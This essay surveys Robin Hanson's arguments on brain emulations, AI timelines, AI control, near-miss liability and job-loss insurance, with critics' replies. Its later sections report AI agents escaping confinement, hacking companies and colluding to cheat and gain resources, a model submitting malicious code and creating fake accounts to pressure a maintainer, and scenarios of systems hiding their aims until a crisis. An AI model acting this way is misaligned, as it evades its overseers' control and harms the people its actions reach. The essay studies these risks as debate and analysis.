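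This is a good answer for the first ems, because nobody will yet know how to redesign them, but it is weaker for later ones. A commenter under Hanson's reply pointed out that an em modified to do the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry, so searching for such changes would be very profitable. Hanson said he was offering no long-term assurances.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, argued that ems would be robot-like from the start. On Econlib, he asked why firms would not copy the humblest workaholics they could find, people content to serve. He also expected ems to be slaves. An employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death to see how much they can do, then punish every later copy that falls short. He thought few people would object, because few would regard ems as human. Caplan doubts that a simulation would be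 conscious, and complained that Hanson quietly assumes in the book that ems are as human as anyone else.

Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. He wrote in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that torture is not what motivates them. After reading about the economics of slavery at Caplan's suggestion, he reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could not find a rationale for making all ems slaves.

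The two also tried to measure their disagreement. Caplan had said that docile ems would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong, so Hanson asked him to check five random pages. Caplan found 80% wrong. Hanson recounted the same list in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and got 63%, or 31% without the objections that depended on robot-like ems. Five pages are a small sample, but the exercise shows how much of the book depends on who gets copied. Hanson has the better evidence about skilled work today, but it comes from workers who can quit, and an em whose owner controls the hardware might not be able to.

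### Bottlenecks and the safety of human property

Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". A printer that copies itself in five weeks still needs land, minerals and permission to build, and zoning rules alone could greatly slow growth. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he took "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

Hanson replied that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles like these delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He thinks a city or nation that removed its obstacles first might soon dominate the world, which would be a strong reason to remove them.

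Hanson's reply convincingly rebuts Caplan's claim that the economy can never double even in a year, but it doesn't establish a doubling time of a month. The time a printer takes to copy itself is closer to a lower limit on the economy's doubling time than to an estimate of it, because the whole economy, including its slowest essential parts, must grow along with the printers.

Fast growth also makes human property less safe. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance in a calendar year would be about 40%, because so many em generations would pass in that time. In his review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought that ems much smarter than humans would find a way to trick or threaten people out of their wealth.

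In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that clever people have never taken everything from the rest, and that wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated even now. But clever people in the past were a small minority, and they did not think a thousand times faster than their neighbours. He told Caplan only that survival was "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what would come after the age of em, which might last a year or two.

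### AI and brain emulation in 2026

Everything so far assumes that ems come before other human-level AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that his own part of AI research had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. Among other veterans he asked, Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. At 5 to 10% every twenty years, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries, while he expected emulation in about one century.

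Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys of AI researchers, who mostly expected human-level AI within fifty years, and relied on informal conversations instead. Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist about emulation. Alexander also pointed out that engineers have rarely succeeded by copying biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane did not flap its wings.

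Hanson's method also gives very different results with different respondents. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied it to a larger survey from 2016 and got 36 years, but 142 years for people with at least two decades in their subfield. Extrapolating at a steady rate is also doubtful. In that survey, 67% of respondents said progress was speeding up. Computing power for AI had grown roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years the experts were looking back on. Four centuries of the same growth would multiply it by 10^60, which is physically absurd, so either progress would slow or much less computing power would be enough.

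In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He added that experienced researchers agreed it was not close. In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the horizon under discussion was 60 to 90 years.

Late in 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. At Cardie's rate, natural language would have needed another eighty years from 2013. AI is still uneven, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists AI's struggles to run a business among the year's evidence. Hanson derived his date for full human-level AI from a slow, steady rate of progress that was clearly wrong, but the date itself can't be called wrong yet because it hasn't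 arrived.

Brain emulation is nowhere near what The Age of Em describes. In 2016 Alexander noted that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons. In 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a simulated fruit fly, an animal with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly. An em must also have the memories of a particular person, while a simulated fly can be convincing without those of any particular fly.

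According to the project page of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), microscopes and other tools for studying brains have improved a great deal since the field's standard roadmap appeared more than fifteen years ago, but fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation.

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson revised his argument so that it no longer depended on ems coming first. Old technologies often survive beside new ones, as wood has beside steel, and he thinks brains are so well integrated that ordinary software will struggle to match them at some tasks. Once ems run on the same hardware as other AI, they could take back many jobs. He raised to 80% his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide, even if ems earned only a tenth of world income.

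That depends on AI leaving many jobs that brains do better, and the range of such jobs is shrinking quickly. This also makes the em era harder to date. Hanson once calculated on Overcoming Bias that if ems arrived halfway through a three-century wait for AI, the economy would double ten times before AI arrived. There would be no such period if AI came before ems.

### Forecasts that apply to other AI

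The book's economics may hold even if brain emulations are never built. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, argued in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that workers who can be copied would transform growth whether they were ems or AI. Hanson had made a similar distinction in his 2012 talk, first listing what would follow from any robot that can replace people and then turning to ems.

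| Forecast | What it depends on | Does it apply to other AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One trained worker can fill millions of jobs | Cheap copying | Yes, and developers already use AI models this way |
| Pay falls towards running cost | Competition between copies | Yes, in jobs that AI can do completely |
| The economy grows much faster | Factories that can produce workers | Yes, with the same bottlenecks |
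| Fast minds crowd into dense cities | Frequent meetings without delay | Only where AIs must exchange messages quickly |
| Clans, romances and retirement | Memories of a human life | No |

The wage argument is simpler for current AI, because nobody has to offer a model an acceptable wage before copying it. But the price of using a model need not fall to its running cost. Hanson noted in 1994 that sellers of trained ems might charge well above the cost of another copy to recover what they had spent on training. An AI company with few rivals might also charge more than its running cost. If running a model costs $3 an hour and the company charges $8, human pay in that job falls towards $8 and the company keeps the $5 difference.

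Hanson's case for human safety is weaker for AI other than ems. He hoped that ems would respect human property because they would share laws and banks with humans and have human friends and relatives. Other AI could depend on the same laws and banks, but it would have no human relatives and no memory of having been a person.

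## Control, liability and the case for waiting on AI risk

AI that has never been a person may have no attachment to people, so its owners would need other ways to keep it working for them. Hanson sees this as an *agency problem*, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests and not their own. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and citizens have it with generals. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was alarming many of the people he followed online, he based his answer to them on this comparison. The argument of *AI Risk Again* has five main premises:

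1. Controlling an AI venture is an agency problem, like controlling a firm.
2. Competition between ventures keeps the losses from imperfect control tolerable, even if AI makes them two to four times as large as today's.
3. The transition to an AI economy will take about a decade, which leaves time for ordinary testing to reveal misbehaviour.
4. People learn to control a technology mainly by using it, so most work on controlling future AI should wait.
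5. Rules that come from fear could stop progress altogether, instead of just delaying it.

Hanson concludes that people should carry on as they are, and put more effort into control once they can see specific, serious problems. The second premise holds only if each venture is a small part of the world economy, so it fails if one project can foom.

### What imperfect control would cost

Managers who know more about a firm than its owners do can use that knowledge to benefit themselves, and economists call the gain an agency rent. Hanson thinks that leaders of non-profits and publicly traded companies take larger rents than leaders of private firms, and that people who are culturally distant from their leaders, such as the poor, lose more to these rents. He allows that rents could be higher with AIs, because AIs could be more distant from humans than any manager is, and also faster and more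 capable. Occasionally an AI might take over a whole venture, as military officers sometimes take over a country, but the other ventures would carry on.

The long-run effect of such rents depends on what the AIs do with them. Suppose humans own everything at first, and their wealth would double in each period if the AIs took nothing. If the AIs take 10% of the gains and reinvest that share at the same return, humans still own 60% of the total after ten periods. If the AIs take 40%, humans own only 11%, though they are 110 times as rich as at the start.

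Hanson accepts this kind of outcome more readily than his critics do. In Quillette he grants that humans could live comfortably but no longer run civilisation, perhaps because AIs had earned the leading positions under the rules people now apply to each other. He writes of "our AI descendants" and compares the fear of them to "othering", the habit of treating an unfamiliar group with suspicion or hostility. Society might also become something people alive today would dislike, but he regards that as a danger of any long period of change, with or without AI.

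The comparison with descendants leaves out that children, even if they reject their parents' beliefs, inherit human emotions and grow up among the people they will replace. Hanson answers that firms will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into jobs made for humans. Developers and customers would choose the AIs' values, test them in unusual situations, and suffer most of the harm from any mistakes. A reader of the essay objected that developers can't really choose the values of current systems. Another pointed out that GPT-4 behaved much better after OpenAI had trained it to. Both may be right, since training can improve the behaviour people observe without determining what a system will do in untested situations.

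Hanson thinks people mostly obey the law because they fear punishment, and that groups rarely seize others' property because they might be the next victims, so he doesn't rely on AIs being kind. He also advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it, because a revolt could be terrible and owning the workers brings in little if AI wages are close to subsistence. This argument holds only where competition has removed most of the profit from owning AI.

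Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, replied that the law protects a weak group only as long as the strong want it to. His example was a Jew in Poland in 1940. Hanson's mechanism would work best among many different AIs that had reason to fear one another, and it would protect humans less if the AIs could agree to rob only humans.

*What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control of AI without a foom. In the first, people train AI to pursue what they can measure. A police force's AI might reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. As such systems take over more decisions, people slowly lose the ability to correct them. In the second, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. These systems behave well while that is the best way to gain influence. Then a crisis, such as a war, sets off many failures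 at once.

The second possibility is a serious problem for Hanson's premise that competing ventures mostly fail at different times. He correctly predicted that AI designs would converge and that developers would reuse one another's work. But if thousands of firms run copies of the same few models, they also share those models' flaws.

Hanson often points out that large organisations are already "superintelligent" and that people mostly keep them under control. Shapira objected that a corporation can only be as clever as its employees' brains allow, so it is weak evidence about an AI far smarter than any human. Hanson answered that research on agency problems has so far given no reason to think agents' rents grow with the difference in intelligence. That research can't settle the question, because it is mostly about people, and Shapira expects AIs and humans to differ in ability far more than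 people do.

### Whether testing would reveal the problem

In 2023 Hanson described almost all computer systems as "very well tested", and expected the same practices to catch misbehaving AI. Readers cited two famous bugs as counterexamples. Heartbleed, in an encryption library used by much of the internet, went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, in a common logging tool, for about seven. Hanson answered that firms track their revenue closely and quickly investigate when customers leave. But an AI hiding its aims would try to keep customers happy until it was ready to act.

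Events in 2026 provided a better test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents escaped their confines within OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents also worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that the incident was much worse than the company had first implied.

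OpenAI's testing had not kept the agents contained, since they had already hacked other companies when OpenAI told the public. Hanson can fairly say that people discovered the problem before anything irreversible happened. But the extra time for testing in a decade-long transition helps only if the tests work, and good tests will be harder to design for systems whose work people can't follow.

### The debate with Shapira

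Shapira wrote a response to *AI Risk Again* in 2023 and debated Hanson for two hours in 2024. Hanson put the risk of AI destroying humanity at less than 1%, and Shapira at about 50%.

Hanson reached his figure by multiplying the probabilities of about seven assumptions. Shapira objected that the assumptions are not independent, since an AI that has improved by orders of magnitude and has aims unlike ours has probably also got past its owners' monitoring.

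Their deeper disagreement was over how to reason about something new. Shapira asked what rule allowed Hanson to extrapolate from past growth to the danger of AI. He argued that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, people would work out what the explosion does rather than study the history of economic growth. Hanson replied that Shapira had no other basis for estimating rates of change, and was only appealing to uncertainty while adding one unlikely assumption to another.

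Shapira's basis is that he thinks there are fairly simple designs for an AI that can plan its way to almost any goal, and he sees no reason why finding one should take long. But the bomb example works because physicists can calculate an explosion's effects, and nobody can yet calculate the returns to self-improvement in the same way. So the example is a good objection to relying on trends alone, but it doesn't support a figure like 50%.

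In the debate, Shapira treated intelligence as a single ability to steer the world towards a goal, and argued that one mind could have far more of it than any human. Hanson doubted that such a single ability exists. As in his debates with Yudkowsky, he attributed human power to knowledge that people copy from one another. Shapira answered that copying alone would never have produced the theory of relativity. He added that if the spread of innovations matters most, a single huge AI would have an enormous advantage, because its parts could share a discovery in under a millisecond.

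They also disagreed about what would count as a warning. Hanson watches how many jobs AI takes over, and expects to have time to react when that number starts to climb. Shapira watches how many kinds of task AI can do and how well it does them. He compared people who wait for economic data to tigers during the Industrial Revolution. The tigers had a few decades to adapt, but genetic adaptation would have taken hundreds of thousands of years.

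By late 2026, AI was solving famous mathematical problems while the US economy grew at an ordinary rate. That supports Shapira's point that job and output figures can lag far behind AI's abilities, but it doesn't show that those abilities on their own lead to disaster. People can also react much faster than genes change, though perhaps not fast enough.

Shapira said that even a foom lasting years or decades would be too fast if humans could neither align the AI nor keep up with it. If he is right, Hanson's ten-year transition helps only if people use the time to learn how to control AI.

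### The case for waiting

Hanson argued for waiting in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. He told AI Impacts that people would know more about the problem later, and that money and effort spent early would not be available then, so anyone who wanted to start early needed a strong reason. In 2023 he added that, similarly, people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. He recommended saving resources for later, or improving control of existing organisations through tools such as decision markets, in which people bet on the results of each option before anyone chooses.

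Shapira agreed that people know too little about controlling future AI, but thought the rest of the comparison failed. Someone in 1500 had centuries to learn and no reason to expect a twentieth-century army within his lifetime. Hanson's argument is strongest if AI is far off, which he has long expected.

Hanson also worried about the harm early action could do. He argued that rules driven by fear of nuclear disasters had kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years. He thought many people worried about AI assumed that slowing it would only delay progress, but he feared that much of that progress would never happen. He compared their reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an enormous loss justifies almost any sacrifice. Shapira replied that the worriers he knew put the risk at 5% or more, which is not tiny.

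The nuclear example shows that regulation can do lasting damage, but not how often. It is mainly an argument against broad restrictions, not against research on controlling AI, which needn't slow progress much.

Hanson advised waiting for concrete problems, which leaves open when to stop waiting. In March 2023 he said that chatbots were especially unlike the AIs people feared, which were broadly capable agents that would improve themselves and hide their intentions. Since then, AI has done a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI's agents have escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies. By Hanson's standard, there is now much more to learn from systems in use than in 2023, and a better case for spending money on AI risk.

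### Liability for near misses

Hanson wanted a policy that would make sense whether the risk of foom was high or low. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he reasoned that for every catastrophe there should be many near misses, such as an AI failing to hide its plans, or taking control of itself but lacking the ability to do great damage. If owners had to pay heavily for harm in such cases, with higher payments for closer misses, they would also work to prevent the catastrophe.

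The law already has most of the tools. A driver usually pays for an accident only if he was careless. Someone who uses dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for any harm it does, however careful he was, because courts find it hard to say how much care is enough. Hanson would apply this second rule, called *strict liability*, to AI. He would add punitive damages, since some harms escape any penalty, and make owners carry insurance, since the damages might exceed their wealth. The owner would owe

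D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier above 1. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property from others.

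Suppose M is $10 million, H is $1 million and F is 3. If an AI causes the harm with none of the conditions present, its owner pays $11 million. With four conditions the owner pays $891 million, and with all eight about $72 billion. Each further condition triples the payment, so the owner of an AI that already meets several has a strong reason to prevent the next one.

The formula gives an odd answer when a near miss hurts nobody. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute said that no harm resulted. The model acted as an agent, deceived people and arguably had a wide scope of tasks. With H at zero, N at 3 and the same values as before for M and F, the formula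 gives $270 million.

But when someone asked what counts as a near miss, Hanson said that an AI must have played a part in hurting someone. By that definition nobody would owe anything, though the full $270 million might be owed if a court decided that the maintainer had lost an hour of work. A smaller M would reduce this jump, but it would also weaken the penalty for accidents that are revealing but do little damage. It is also unclear who would pay, because the institute ran the test but Anthropic built the model.

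Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a similar approach for American courts. He would treat developing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. Courts could then award punitive damages for a harm small enough to compensate if the same conduct had risked a disaster too large to pay for or insure.

Yudkowsky said that if governments enforced Hanson's rules worldwide, "I could see it actually helping". Peter McCluskey, who also supported the idea, expected some countries to let companies buy insurance from firms that could never pay. He wanted the most ambitious labs everywhere to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Unlike Hanson, he would penalise a near miss even if it did no clear harm. For an AI that gained apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, he suggested a penalty of roughly $10 billion,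 give or take a factor of ten.

McCluskey also guessed how such rules might turn out if countries reached some kind of agreement on them:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| A permanent ban in practice, because insurers refuse to offer cover | 5% |
| A leaky ban that delays AI but gives reckless developers an opening | 55% |
| A delay of a year or two and more safety research, at an acceptable cost | 10% |
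| A few large companies that can afford the insurance | 10% |
| Little effect | 20% |

He put the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%, but thought that was still a great deal given how dangerous he considered the situation. He estimated that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company can pay for human extinction. He worried most about labs that were overconfident about safety, but thought they would still respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident.

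One critic objected that courts award damages for harms, not risks, and that nobody could sue after an extinction. Hanson's proposal avoids this by penalising developers for lesser harms, but some disasters may not be preceded by any. An AI able to hide its aims until it was sure to succeed would cause no accidents beforehand. The events of 2026 suggest that current systems are not like that, since they misbehaved long before they could have succeeded. Heavy penalties could still make the problem worse if developers trained away the misbehaviour that people notice and left its causes in place.

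### Insurance against losing work

Hanson considers a sudden loss of jobs more plausible than a foom. He has long promoted a kind of insurance against such a loss, and did so again in 2023. An issuer would take a broad fund of shares, bonds and property from around the world and split each unit into two claims. The first becomes a full unit if robots suddenly take most jobs before a set date, and the second becomes a full unit if they don't. Workers would buy the first claim and investors the second. Hanson's example of a trigger is a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years.

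If a full unit cost $100 and the first claim sold for $3, the implied chance of mass job loss would be about 3%, or somewhat less if workers were willing to pay extra for safety. Hanson prefers this to a basic income funded by local taxes, because the new AI wealth might arise in other countries.

Hanson calculated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. That would cover only one year's lost wages. It could still be enough under his forecast, in which the payout would be in assets that might double every few months. If growth stayed close to its present rate, a young worker would need many times as much cover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replied that the more people bought insurance, the smaller the damage would be.

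AI is now a minor subject on Hanson's blog. Of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026, only one was about AI, and most of the others were about culture and morality. The AI post was titled *Don't Other AIs*, which was also his advice in 2023.
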